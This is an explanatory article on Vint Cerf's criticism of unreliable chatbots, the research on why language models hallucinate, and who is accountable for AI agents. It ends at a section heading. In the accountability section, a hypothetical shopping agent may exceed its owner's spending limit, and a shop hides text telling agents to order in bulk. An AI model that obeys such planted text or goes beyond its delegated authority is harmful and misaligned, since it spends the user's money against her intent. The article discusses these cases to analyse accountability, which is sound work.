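# Vint Cerf on the reliability of chatbots and the rush to deploy AI

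## Who Vint Cerf is and what he told investors in February 2023

Vint Cerf (born 1943) is an American computer scientist who worked with Robert Kahn to design TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that joins separate networks into the internet. A protocol is a set of agreed rules that independent systems use to exchange messages. Since February 2023, Cerf has warned against building businesses on chatbots that fluently state falsehoods, and he has asked who is responsible for what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do.

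Cerf and Kahn's work on TCP/IP in the 1970s won them the 2004 Turing Award. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2005), the professional society that gives the award, likened it to a Nobel for computing. Cerf was president of the ACM from 2012 to 2014. In October 2005 he joined Google as a vice president and "chief internet evangelist", a public advocate for the internet. An audience in 2023 had reason to listen to him both because he had helped build the internet and because he worked for a company that was about to sell chatbots.

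Cerf left Google in July 2026, aged 83. The computer scientist Dave Patterson broke the news at a conference on 30 June, according to CircleID's *Vinton Cerf Retires After Two Decades at Google* (2026). The News International's *Father of the internet Vint Cerf is retiring from Google* (2026) quotes Patterson as saying "a week from today", which suggests 7 July, though the exact day is unclear. The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity* (2026), published on 16 July, says Cerf left "last week" and moved on to the problem of identifying AI agents, systems that take actions for people.

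Cerf has repeatedly said he is not an expert on AI and has asked better-qualified readers for better ideas, so the strength of his warnings depends on the reasons he gives for them.

Those warnings first concerned chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Bard (later Gemini) that use a large language model (LLM) to answer in conversation. An LLM is a neural network, a mesh of simple computing units with adjustable connections. Engineers train it on vast amounts of text to predict the next word in a sequence, then tune it to answer requests. The beginner's guide *Language Models* (2023) points out that the idea of predicting the next word has been around for decades. A chatbot builds a reply by adding one likely piece of text after another, and nothing in that step compares the reply with the facts. Engineers call fluent output that is false or unsupported a hallucination.

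### The TechSurge summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within two months it had over 100 million monthly users, a mark TikTok took nine months to reach and Instagram two and a half years, according to Prakash (2023, *Tech leaders from Google search boss Prabhakar Raghavan*). Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023 and soon announced a search engine and browser with ChatGPT built in. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised on an earnings call to release the company's own technology "very soon", and Google announced Bard days later, on 6 February (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and Quora had plans too.

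Before the public could try Bard, Google's promotional video for it contained a false answer about the James Webb Space Telescope and the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which Reuters spotted. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 9% in a day, reducing its market value by nearly $100 billion. Google employees called the launch "rushed" and "botched", according to The Week's *Google didn't believe Bard AI was 'really ready' for a product yet*.

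Cerf spoke the following Monday, 13 February, at the TechSurge Deep Tech Summit, which the venture capital firm Celesta Capital held at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. Lareina Yee, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, interviewed him before an audience of investors, founders and company executives. Cerf said that everybody was talking about ChatGPT "or Google's version of that" and knew that it did not always work as people would like. iPhone in Canada's *Google’s ‘Chief Internet Evangelist’ Warns Against Hasty Investments in AI Chatbots* (2023) reports that he asked the audience not to invest merely because a chatbot is "really cool, even though it doesn't work quite right all the time."

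Cerf's best-known sentence was addressed to people raising money, although headlines presented it as advice to investors. *‘Father of the internet’ Vint Cerf tells investors to think* (Prakash, 2023) reports him saying that anyone who thinks "I can sell this to investors because it's a hot topic" should not do it. Cerf introduced the point as "an ethical issue". A warning to investors would concern the risk of losing money, but this one concerns founders' honesty, because they should not use a trend to sell something they know isn't ready.

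In the edited transcript that the organiser published as Celesta Capital's *Tech Trends Outlook* (2023), he then says that engineers like himself should tame these systems so that they cause less trouble, and he asks both engineers and entrepreneurs to be thoughtful about "what it is that you might be unleashing". The care required depends on how the technology is used. A poor short story does little damage, but bad advice with medical consequences can do a great deal, so the makers should work on the worst case first.

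John Hennessy, the chairman of Alphabet and a former president of Stanford University, spoke at the same summit and agreed with much of this. He said Google had been "hesitant to productize" its chatbot because it did not think the system was ready, though he considered Bard a great piece of technology as a demonstration. He estimated that generative AI, which produces text or images, was still one to two years from being truly useful to the broader public (D'Cruze, 2023, *'Google was hesitant'*). SiliconANGLE's *'Salad shooter'* (2023) reported that he also complained that day that ChatGPT was "confident even when it's wrong".

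Cerf and Hennessy disagreed about how soon engineers could fix the fault. Cerf thought they were "a long way away" from retraining chatbots to say fewer wrong things, because people can supply very few corrections compared with the amount of text used in training. Hennessy saw several ways forward: more carefully chosen training text, lower costs, and smaller models for particular tasks. In Celesta Capital's *Tech Trend Outlook* (2023), Hennessy says that he has never seen a technology move as fast, and that artificial general intelligence, once forecast to be 40 or 50 years away, is now expected 10 or 20 years sooner. His advice was to "get the technology out there and then make it practical."

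He also said that nobody wants to put out a system that says wrong or toxic things. The two remarks are consistent only if "out there" means demonstrations and trials, which is roughly how he described Bard. The disagreement has practical consequences for investors, because a company founded now on an unreliable chatbot is merely early if the errors will mostly be gone in a year or two, but its customers will keep finding them if they persist.

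### The argument in steps

Cerf was answering questions on a stage and never set his case out formally. Reconstructed from the various reports, it runs like this:

1. Chatbots do not reliably do what buyers expect of them.
2. Some people will use them for their own benefit and against the interests of others.
3. The popularity of a product is no evidence that it is fit for its purpose.
4. So popularity alone is no reason to invest in chatbots, or to ask others to.

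Someone could accept all four steps and still fund a chatbot company, if they had a better reason than the excitement. Cerf did not call for development to stop. He praised machine translation as remarkably good and urged his listeners to find jobs that the tools do well, citing AlphaFold, the protein-structure work of Google's sister company DeepMind, as an example.

Few people in the industry would have disputed the first premise that week. ChatGPT had given Cerf a biography of himself with errors in it (he compared the program to a "salad shooter"), and when he asked for an emoji at the end of a sentence, it left the emoji out and apologised. Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of Google's search engine, had just told a German newspaper that such systems could produce a "convincing but completely fictitious answer." But the premise depends on what the buyer expects. A novelist may not mind invention,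 and a company that pays someone to check every answer can tolerate some errors. In TechNewsWorld's *‘Father of Internet’ Warns Sinking Money Into Cool AI May Be Uncool*, Greg Sterling of the analysis site Near Media said that strong human oversight could reduce the risks. However, paying for that oversight would reduce the savings that made the chatbot attractive. The premise also describes the products of early 2023, and better products could make it false.

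Cerf's words for the second premise survive in two versions. In the organiser's transcript, people "will often seek to do that which is to their benefit", which is true of almost everyone and mostly harmless. TechNewsWorld's version ends with "and not yours", and the argument depends on that ending, which Cerf's own experience supports. He recalled that in the internet's early days a person who sent spam became a pariah, whereas now everyone gets dozens of unwanted messages a day. Hennessy made the same complaint at the summit and added that he did not think Cerf had foreseen people using the internet "to do evil things", according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2023).

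People can misuse any powerful technology, as Cerf said. He also said that people had mostly benefited from the internet despite the abuse. The risk of misuse alone is therefore no more a reason for investors to avoid chatbots than spam was a reason to avoid email companies in the 1990s. But it does support his other request, that builders think about abuse before they release a product.

The third premise is too strong. People tend to come back to things that help them, so 100 million users are some evidence that ChatGPT was useful for something. They are also excellent evidence of demand, which investors care about a great deal. But the number did not measure accuracy. Cerf complained that a reader cannot tell "an eloquently expressed lie" from a factual statement, and if he is right, a satisfied user may simply not have noticed the mistake. Popularity is a much better guide to the quality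 of a restaurant, where diners can taste the food, than to the quality of medical advice from a chatbot. With the premise weakened in this way, the conclusion still holds for any use in which being right matters and the user cannot easily check.

### Objections

On the day of the talk, SiliconANGLE raised the most obvious objection, that both speakers were with Google and so would naturally doubt the work of OpenAI and Microsoft. Google was behind and stood to gain if everyone slowed down. In Cerf's defence, he named Google's product alongside ChatGPT, and Google was itself guilty of the haste he criticised. This helps him less than it first appears, because Bard's failure was already public and admitting it did him little harm. Also, if investors had taken his advice, Google's small rivals would have lost funding, while Google could still have paid for Bard out of its own profits. This does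 not prove that he spoke for his employer's benefit, but it is a reason to give his standing less weight and to check his claims. His main factual claim was easy to check, since anyone could ask ChatGPT about a subject they knew well and count the errors.

Another objection is that engineers find faults by releasing products early. The Bard episode is good evidence for this, since outsiders found within days an error that Google had missed in its own advertising. Cerf's advice to entrepreneurs at the same event also lends the objection some support. He said that if something isn't working, it is best to find out as soon as possible. But he would add that the people using the product at the time bear the consequences of its faults. A bad story wastes a few minutes, while bad medical advice may harm someone's health. The objection therefore supports trials in low-stakes uses, but it is a poor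 argument for giving patients an untested chatbot. His remark about the trickle of human corrections also counts against the objection, though not decisively, because a product with 100 million users can collect far more corrections than a laboratory can.

Cerf was criticizing the motive and the haste, not forecasting the size of the market. As a market forecast, "wait" would have been bad advice, since more than a billion people now use AI and an investor who read the headlines in February 2023 and stayed away missed the start of that. But the growth of the whole field is weak evidence about any one company that raised money in 2023 because chatbots were fashionable. The analysts who spoke to TechNewsWorld were right that his plea would not slow anyone down. Sterling predicted that market pressure and financial incentives would "outweigh ethical restraint", and Ben Kobren of Neeva, an AI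 search company, said that ChatGPT had already pushed the industry forward faster than anyone had anticipated. Both were describing how companies behave, and Cerf can still be right about how they ought to behave even if nobody listened.

Character.AI ran a service that let people talk with chatbots for company and entertainment, and investors once valued the company at over $1 billion. In 2024 Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. Families sued both companies over harm to minors who used the service, including deaths. Late in 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its bots, and in January 2026 both companies agreed to settle several of the lawsuits.

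Character.AI seems to combine the things Cerf feared, a popular product, a great deal of money, and harm that its makers had not prevented. But the lawsuits against the company were about harm to children, not factual error, which was his main complaint about chatbots. A companion chatbot is also close to fiction, which Cerf had treated as the safe use when he contrasted a bad story with bad medical advice. Sorting products by whether they deal in facts would therefore have classed Character.AI as harmless. His more general request, to work out the worst case before release, would have served its makers better, because it leads them to ask who will be using the product and in what state of mind. Still, one company is limited evidence. The settlements did not establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths, and the lawsuits do not show whether the company's backers made or lost money.

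## Why chatbots state false things with confidence

Cerf tested chatbots on facts about his own life. One test was the biography he described at the February 2023 talk. He reported another that year in "Large Language Models", a column for Communications of the ACM. He typed "Write a 700-word obituary for Vint Cerf" into a publicly available chatbot, and the reply mixed true statements with many invented ones.

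The obituary is a flawed test because Cerf was alive, so the program had to make up a death or refuse. But the request gave it no reason to make up parts of his career, and it had made the same kind of error in the biography, where the request contained no false premise.

Cerf's explanation starts with tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits text into before an LLM processes it. During training, the LLM learns statistical relations between tokens, such as which ones tend to appear together and in what order. When someone asks for an obituary, the LLM generates text from those relations. Obituaries of computer scientists resemble one another. They give a university, an employer and some prizes, and a sentence that is true of one engineer reads just as well with another's name in it. The LLM can therefore combine a true fact about Cerf with a true fact about somebody else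 and produce a false statement.

This is what he meant by calling ChatGPT a salad shooter, a kitchen gadget that slices vegetables and throws them into a bowl. "It mixes [facts] together because it doesn't know any better," he said, according to SiliconANGLE. Cerf thought chatbots could produce falsehoods even when trained on accurate text. In an interview for Battelle Media's *Vint Cerf* (2024), he again described factual material "conflated into counterfactual output".

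Cerf had earlier called machine learning brittle. Engineers use the word for systems that work well on cases like those they were built for but fail abruptly on others. Recombination is a different fault, which can make a chatbot get even an ordinary question wrong.

### Facts with no pattern

Three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech later gave a mathematical argument for Cerf's claim about true sources. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a network that fits its training text well should still be expected to produce errors, even if that text contains none.

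Their proof compares writing a valid answer with the easier job of looking at a finished answer and judging whether it is valid. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible answer, so anyone can turn it into a judge by counting an answer as valid when its probability is above a set level. If the network turns out to be a poor judge, it must also be a poor writer. For a network that has learned from text but has had no further tuning, the result is:

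error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

The misjudgement rate is the share of answers the network misjudges when half of those put to it are valid and half are random errors. For birthdays, the second term is only about half a percentage point (2 ÷ 364), because each person has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 possible wrong dates.

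Miscalibration is a mismatch between the network's probabilities and the frequencies in the text. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. Ordinary training pushes this term towards zero, because a miscalibrated network could improve its predictions by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. That leaves the first term. A network that could only guess at random whether a date was right would misjudge half of them, and nearly all the dates it produced would be wrong.

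The number of facts that are this hopeless depends on how often the training text repeats them. Kalai and colleagues calculate it with a method Alan Turing devised for estimating what a sample has missed. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, about a fifth of her next sightings should be of species new to her. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, an untuned network should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since many documents give it, but a less famous person's may appear only once, in an obituary.

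This theory explains the mixture of right and wrong answers in Cerf's results better than the salad shooter comparison does. A salad shooter chops everything alike, but an LLM is much more reliable on some facts than on others. Many documents say that Cerf co-designed TCP/IP, and very few give the details of his minor appointments, so a chatbot should tend to get the first right and invent the second. The theory also explains why he could be so impressed by machine learning in other areas, such as weather prediction and the shapes of proteins. Those have stable patterns to learn, whereas a person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them.

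Kalai and his fellow researchers asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT gave the right university, the wrong year and the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama placed it at MIT in 2007. ChatGPT's answer in particular resembles Cerf's salad, since nearly every part of it belongs in a computer scientist's biography. The researchers chose the example to illustrate the fault, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

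Other errors come from the form in which the program receives text. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. The program gets the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. Better engineering can fix this kind of error, but reasoning can't recover a birthday that was never in the training text, so the program has to look it up or state that it can't answer.

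The theory is less about truth than its vocabulary suggests. In the earlier version, which Kalai published with Santosh Vempala in 2024, a fact is any statement in the body of documents from which the training text comes, according to *Innovation* (2026). By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one, but it can repeat Wikipedia's mistakes without hallucinating. The 2025 paper does separate valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Cerf was right that true sources are not enough, but real training text also contains plenty of errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse than their minimum for that reason.

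### Why chatbots seldom admit ignorance

A program could admit that it doesn't know something, just as a person can admit to forgetting a birthday. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but few people would pay for it. Kalai and colleagues think commercial chatbots guess rather than admit they don't know because of how developers test them.

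Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. A guess earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so a developer who wants a high score should want the model to guess. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, a guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining is better.

The researchers propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, in each test and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" always scores 0. A model with probability p of being right scores (p − t)/(1 − t) on average by answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table gives the average score for answering under three penalties.

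| Penalty for a wrong answer | 30% sure | 60% sure | 95% sure | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 9 | −6 | −3 | 0.5 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination would not help much, because a cautious model would still score lower than one that guesses on all the others.

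The arithmetic is sound, but the researchers did not retrain a model under their proposed scoring to see how its answers changed, so the paper does not show how much of the problem it explains. Their explanation is also convenient for a developer. OpenAI decides what to reward in its own training, and it could penalise wrong answers however the public tests score them. It would then risk a lower place in the rankings, which is why the researchers want everyone to change the tests together. But putting the ranking first is a commercial choice, and it resembles the haste that Cerf criticised in 2023.

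There is also evidence against Cerf's remark that the program "doesn't know any better". Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before tuning, the probabilities the model gave its answers matched how often those answers were right. After reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred outputs, the match was worse. So the untuned network contained useful information about which of its answers were doubtful, which a developer could in principle have kept and shown to users. Cerf's comparison to a salad shooter explains how a false sentence can come out of true ones, but it leaves out this information and the people who decide whether a chatbot should give a doubtful answer or withhold it.

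### How Cerf's view changed

In February 2023 Cerf thought chatbots were best used for writing fiction. When someone asked him whether generative AI had any better applications, he replied "Snake oil". A year later he called the programs extraordinary, though "not yet reliable for all possible applications", Battelle Media reported.

Cerf went further in his 2025 *Communications of the ACM* column, *Revenge of the Bots*. He recalled his earlier comments on hallucination and wrote that recent experience had convinced him "that these tools are increasingly useful and reliable". He added that Google's Gemini had not introduced the praise. This was relevant because he disclosed that he had written all but the column's opening with Gemini's help.

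The assisted part is much more enthusiastic, and it contains all the numbers. According to the column, "some research" indicates improvements of 42% to 68% from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches relevant documents and bases its answer on them. It also reports that prompting a model to reason step by step has raised accuracy by up to 35% in "some studies". The column names none of these studies and does not say what the 42% to 68% is a percentage of. A 50% improvement could mean that errors fall from 10 in 100 to 5 in 100, or that accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. Kalai and colleagues agree that retrieval reduces hallucinations, but point out that a model tuned to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing.

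That leaves Cerf's own sentence as the evidence for his change of mind. It rests on his experience with tools that included his employer's, but he doesn't describe that experience. Still, as a public critic he had good reason to defend his earlier position, so his concession carries some weight. An audit like the one Kalai and colleagues suggest would be stronger evidence. The tester sets several confidence thresholds and measures how often the model answers at each one and how often those answers are wrong. A single error rate can mislead because a developer can lower it by choosing questions about famous people or by letting the model decline difficult questions.

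By February 2026 Cerf no longer treated errors as a reason to keep chatbots to fiction. In *Does AI Now Represent a Paradigm Shift?* (Communications of the ACM, 2026), he answered the title's question with yes. He wrote that the usefulness of LLMs was "tinged perhaps with erroneous hallucinations", but that their output was still proving very useful, for example in programming. He advised matching scrutiny to risk. Someone generating a poem, or images for slides, can check the result lightly, except perhaps for copyright infringement, while investment advice and medical diagnosis or treatment call for much more care. He had drawn nearly the same contrast in 2023, between a poor story and bad medical advice, but had then used it as a reason for holding the tools back.

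Cerf's rule fits the scoring table well. A penalty of 0 suits a poem, and a penalty of 9 or more suits a prescription. Kalai and colleagues would ideally set the penalty by the harm a wrong answer is likely to do, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on who is asking and why. Cerf's rule has the same difficulty, because the user has to know the risk before deciding how closely to check the answer, and a task can seem harmless when it isn't. Writing an obituary, for example, can seem as harmless as writing a story, but a newspaper may print its errors as fact.

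Checking also takes knowledge that the user may not have. Cerf could correct his own obituary, but a patient who asks about a drug usually can't correct the answer. Cerf suggested that developers might train specialised models to find other models' errors, for instance by showing them software with known bugs. This is promising for software, because a programmer can run the code to see whether a reported bug is real. It should work less well for rare facts, such as people's birthdays. A second model trained on much the same text lacks the same facts as the first, so it would have to consult an outside source. It then matters where the information came from, and Cerf has made provenance one of his main remedies.

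In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in September 2026, Cerf called "next-word prediction" a very weak description of what LLMs do. This is compatible with his 2023 explanation, because the phrase describes the form of the output and leaves open how much computation goes into choosing each word. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 both produce text one token at a time, but only R1 could reliably count the Ds. Kalai and colleagues similarly observe that people speak one word at a time. Their proof does not depend on next-word prediction, so rare facts would also cause errors in a system that worked some other way.

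### Unwarranted trust

As the tools improved, Cerf worried more about how people would treat them. In January 2025 he wrote an essay on the year 2035 for Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University. He expected that by then people and AI systems would routinely use imperfect systems, leading to considerable turmoil and unwarranted trust. He thought training users would help, and he asked whether anyone would understand well enough how models produce their outputs.

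Cerf thinks part of the problem is that chatbots sound like people. InternetUA's *«Батько інтернету» Вінтон Серф* (2026), a Ukrainian account of an interview with him, reports that he objects to chatbots using the word "I". When a program's reply begins "I think", users tend to assume, without noticing, that the software has human awareness and experience, and moral limits. Cerf considers this a mistake with practical consequences. A parent can take away a child's phone, but no comparable reward or punishment works on an AI system, so he thinks giving machines the status of persons would be very dangerous. In the Turing test, a person tries to tell whether an unseen partner is a computer. Cerf also proposed a successor, "Turing-2", in which a computer has to tell whether its partner is human.

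Developers do, in a sense, reward and punish their models whenever they use reinforcement learning, but this adjusts the network before release. A user who has received bad advice can't make such adjustments, and the program incurs no penalty that would make its next answer to her more careful.

In his Bulletin article, Cerf describes asking a model to end its replies with "@". It repeatedly failed to do so and apologised. The story closely resembles one he told in 2023 about a missing emoji, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026, and the error is harmless because anyone can see that the "@" is missing. The apologies are more troubling because they mislead. When a colleague apologises for a mistake, we assume she understands what went wrong and will try to avoid repeating it. A chatbot can produce the same words, because they usually follow a complaint, and then make the same mistake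 in its next reply.

Rare errors are harder to guard against than frequent ones. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. Its user has learned to be wary, checks every answer and catches 95 of the errors, missing five. The chatbot's successor gets only 10 of 1,000 wrong, but the user has stopped checking and misses all 10. The time saved would easily be worth five extra mistakes in slides or poems, but not in prescriptions. A tenfold drop in errors can therefore leave the user worse off, which is why Cerf could call chatbots more reliable and worry more about trust without contradicting himself.

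## Who answers for what an AI system says or does

When Cerf discusses trust in AI systems, he moves quickly between provenance, identity, accountability and liability. Improving one can leave the others unchanged. Provenance is where a piece of information came from and who handled it along the way. Identity here means a stable way to tell which system is speaking or acting. A person or company is accountable if others can find out that it must answer for an action and can make it do so. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, usually with money.

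Suppose a chatbot on a pharmacy's website wrongly tells a customer that a medicine is safe with alcohol. If the reply links to an outdated leaflet, she knows the claim's provenance, even if nobody can trace the site's operator. If the reply carries a digital signature, she may be able to prove which chatbot wrote it without learning where the claim came from or who runs the program. A licensed pharmacy is accountable to its regulator even if it kept no record of which program replied and the customer never drank alcohol with the medicine, so has no loss to sue over. If she did fall ill, the operator may be liable, but that helps her little if it has taken the site down and disappeared.

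### Where an answer came from

In Fast Company's *Internet pioneer Vint Cerf*, Cerf asked for "indicia of provenance", signs that tie a chatbot's statements to their sources. He thought splitting text into tokens destroys many of those ties, and said he had no technical answer yet. A chatbot that searches the web before replying avoids part of the problem because it can list the pages it fetched, but the reader still has to open a page to check whether it supports the claim.

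Cerf expects readers to do some of the checking. He told Battelle Media in 2024 that a user should be able to ask which websites an answer drew on and whether sources she trusts corroborate it. He conceded that many people don't want to, "because it takes work", and that they readily accept a false answer that fits what they already believe. He proposed an "internet driver's license", meaning training in the risks of going online, like the lessons teenagers take before they drive. He did not want to require a test before people could use the internet.

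The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC have measured the quality of the sources a trained user would have to check. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about news in 14 languages. They found a significant fault in 45% of roughly 3,000 answers. Particle.news' *Global Study Finds AI Assistants Misstate News in Nearly Half of Responses* reports that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing errors and 20% contained major inaccuracies or outdated facts.

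So at least 11% of answers had seriously faulty sourcing but no major inaccuracy. A reader who followed the links in one of these answers could end up doubting a true statement. The toolkit the EBU and BBC published with the study lists invented links, wrong attributions and sources that users cannot easily open.

Google's Gemini did worst, with significant faults in 76% of its answers, more than double the figure for any other assistant. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* attributes this largely to Gemini's sourcing. Cerf also used Gemini to help write his 2025 column praising such tools.

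The figures describe how assistants answered news questions, where the facts change daily, in 2025. beSpacific notes some improvement since a BBC study earlier that year. The broadcasters also compete with assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their articles, which is a reason to read their recommendations carefully. But those interests don't account for invented links, which anyone can check by clicking.

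Users can only be expected to do so much checking. Someone who asks ten questions a day and gets three links with each answer would need an hour to spend two minutes on every link, and she could use that hour to read the news herself. Cerf's comparison with driving also suggests a limit. A learner practises watching the road, but nobody expects her to test the brakes of every car she gets into, because the manufacturer is responsible for them. A commentary published by Duke University similarly argues that accountability should shift the burden of policing data use from individuals to organisations.

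Cerf told Battelle that companies offering chatbots for high-risk purposes should show evidence of safety, and he agreed that they might have to take on some liability. Training can help readers decide which answers to doubt, but they can't check most answers, so someone else has to be responsible for the ones they can't check.

### When an agent acts

An agent can spend money or make a booking, so its mistakes may do harm before anyone can check them. According to InternetUA's summary, Cerf holds that nobody can blame software and that a person or company must always answer for it. David Bray of the Stimson Center, a think tank, made the same point alongside Cerf in Constellation Research's *The Human Edge in an Age of Agentic AI* (2026), saying that an organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for what the agent does.

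An employee who does something bad can lose her job. At a summit in Berkeley, Rao Surapaneni of Google Cloud asked, "Can you fire an agent?" (*You cannot send an AI agent to jail*, redasadki.me, 2026). Eric Aldana of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, said there that organisations make people earn authority over years but give many agents full authority as soon as they deploy them. He called this a design error. Identifiable people make that decision, which supports Cerf's position. According to an article on AIhub, explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from such decisions.

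The same article raises a difficulty for Cerf's rule, because often no single actor controlled every step that led to the harm. The rule identifies the kind of party that must answer for it, but several people and companies may fit that description.

Suppose a small business owner tells a shopping agent to buy her usual printer ink "and stock up if it's cheap". The agent orders 40 cartridges for $1,200. She blames the platform that runs the agent, and the platform points to her instructions.

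For cases like this Cerf wants an audit trail, a protected record of what the agent did, when and on whose authority. Constellation Research reports that he wants cryptography to make the record verifiable, so that it can serve as evidence. Engineers commonly do this by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short number computed from the entry and from the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

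H is a function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. If the platform later changes an order of 4 cartridges to 40, the fingerprint of that entry changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. The platform could recompute the whole chain, so an outsider must hold copies of the fingerprints from the time of the purchase. A chain of custody documents who held the record between the purchase and the hearing. None of this shows that an entry was true when the platform wrote it, or that the platform recorded everything.

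A good record might settle the dispute over the ink at once. If the owner set a $100 limit, the agent exceeded its authority. If she approved a screen listing 40 cartridges, the mistake was hers. The record might also show that the shop hid text on its page telling agents to order by the case.

But the record may confirm both stories. She wrote those words, the agent acted on them, and nobody asked her to confirm the order. The parties would then agree on the facts but still disagree about whether "stock up" covers 40 cartridges and whether a careful platform would have checked with her first. Those are questions for contracts and courts. Cerf treats the law here as unsettled, and he compared it with the argument over who is liable when a self-driving car hits something.

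According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus*, Mastercard's Caroline Louveaux has described four guardrails for payments by agents: knowing the agent, designing in security, establishing clear consumer intent and ensuring traceability. Establishing clear intent, for example with a confirmation message such as "40 cartridges for $1,200?", would probably have prevented the misunderstanding over the ink, whereas traceability would only have documented it.

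### What the law has settled

The law is clearer when a company's own chatbot misinforms a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

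In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

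The ruling also bears on how much users must check what a chatbot tells them. The chatbot had supplied a link to the correct policy, so Moffatt could have discovered the error, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Moffatt's evidence included a screenshot of the reply. This was a very modest audit trail, but it was enough because only the company could have been responsible for the chatbot's words.

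The case is a weak guide to the dispute over the ink. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt had given the chatbot no instructions that the airline could blame. With the shopping agent, there is also a platform, a shop and perhaps a separate company that built the model.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, also applies to such cases. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This puts much of Cerf's principle into law. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault, so the platform could cite the owner's instructions.

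Delaware may take a different approach. The Next Web mentions a plan there to give agents a legal identity. Companies are also artificial persons that people can sue, so the idea isn't absurd. But a company usually has assets and people who run it. If an agent had legal status but no money, its owner could leave the victim with a claim against an agent that can't pay. Compulsory insurance might solve that, and could even pay victims faster than a lawsuit against several companies would. Cerf's rule is therefore best read as a sensible default that a legislature could depart from if it made sure somebody would pay.

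### Five things to check before an agent acts

An audit trail helps after the damage is done, but in ACM's *From Distributed Intelligence to Verifiable Responsibility*, Cerf, Mallik Tatipamula of the telecoms company Ericsson and the investor David Attermann argue for checks beforehand. In their example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent responds to a shortage by replacing a regulated component with one from a supplier in another country. The supplier has stock and the agent has the budget, so both companies' systems accept the deal. But the substitution breaks the manufacturer's own policy and the rules of the market where it will sell the product, and the part is already on its way by the time compliance staff notice.

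They want five things to be verifiable whenever agents deal with each other:

1. **Identity:** which agent is acting, under a name that persists and that other organisations can check without relying on one central provider.
2. **Authority:** who delegated powers to the agent, and whether those powers cover this action at this moment.
3. **Environment:** which model version and software produced the action, so that nobody has substituted an altered program.
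4. **Compliance:** whether the action obeys company policy and the law, with proof before it goes ahead.
5. **Attribution:** a trail from the action back to the person or company responsible, however many agents handled it on the way.

Only the compliance check would certainly have stopped that shipment, and it looks the hardest to build. Software can easily compare a part number with a list of approved parts, but it would have more trouble proving that a purchase was reasonable or a warning adequate, and many laws depend on such terms. The article does not specify which technology to use or report any tests.

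According to the paper, responsibility "emerges socially" and accountability "must exist technically". The paper describes the evidence that accountability needs, but even a flawless record makes nobody accountable, in the ordinary sense of the word, if no court, regulator or customer can act on it.

### DNSid

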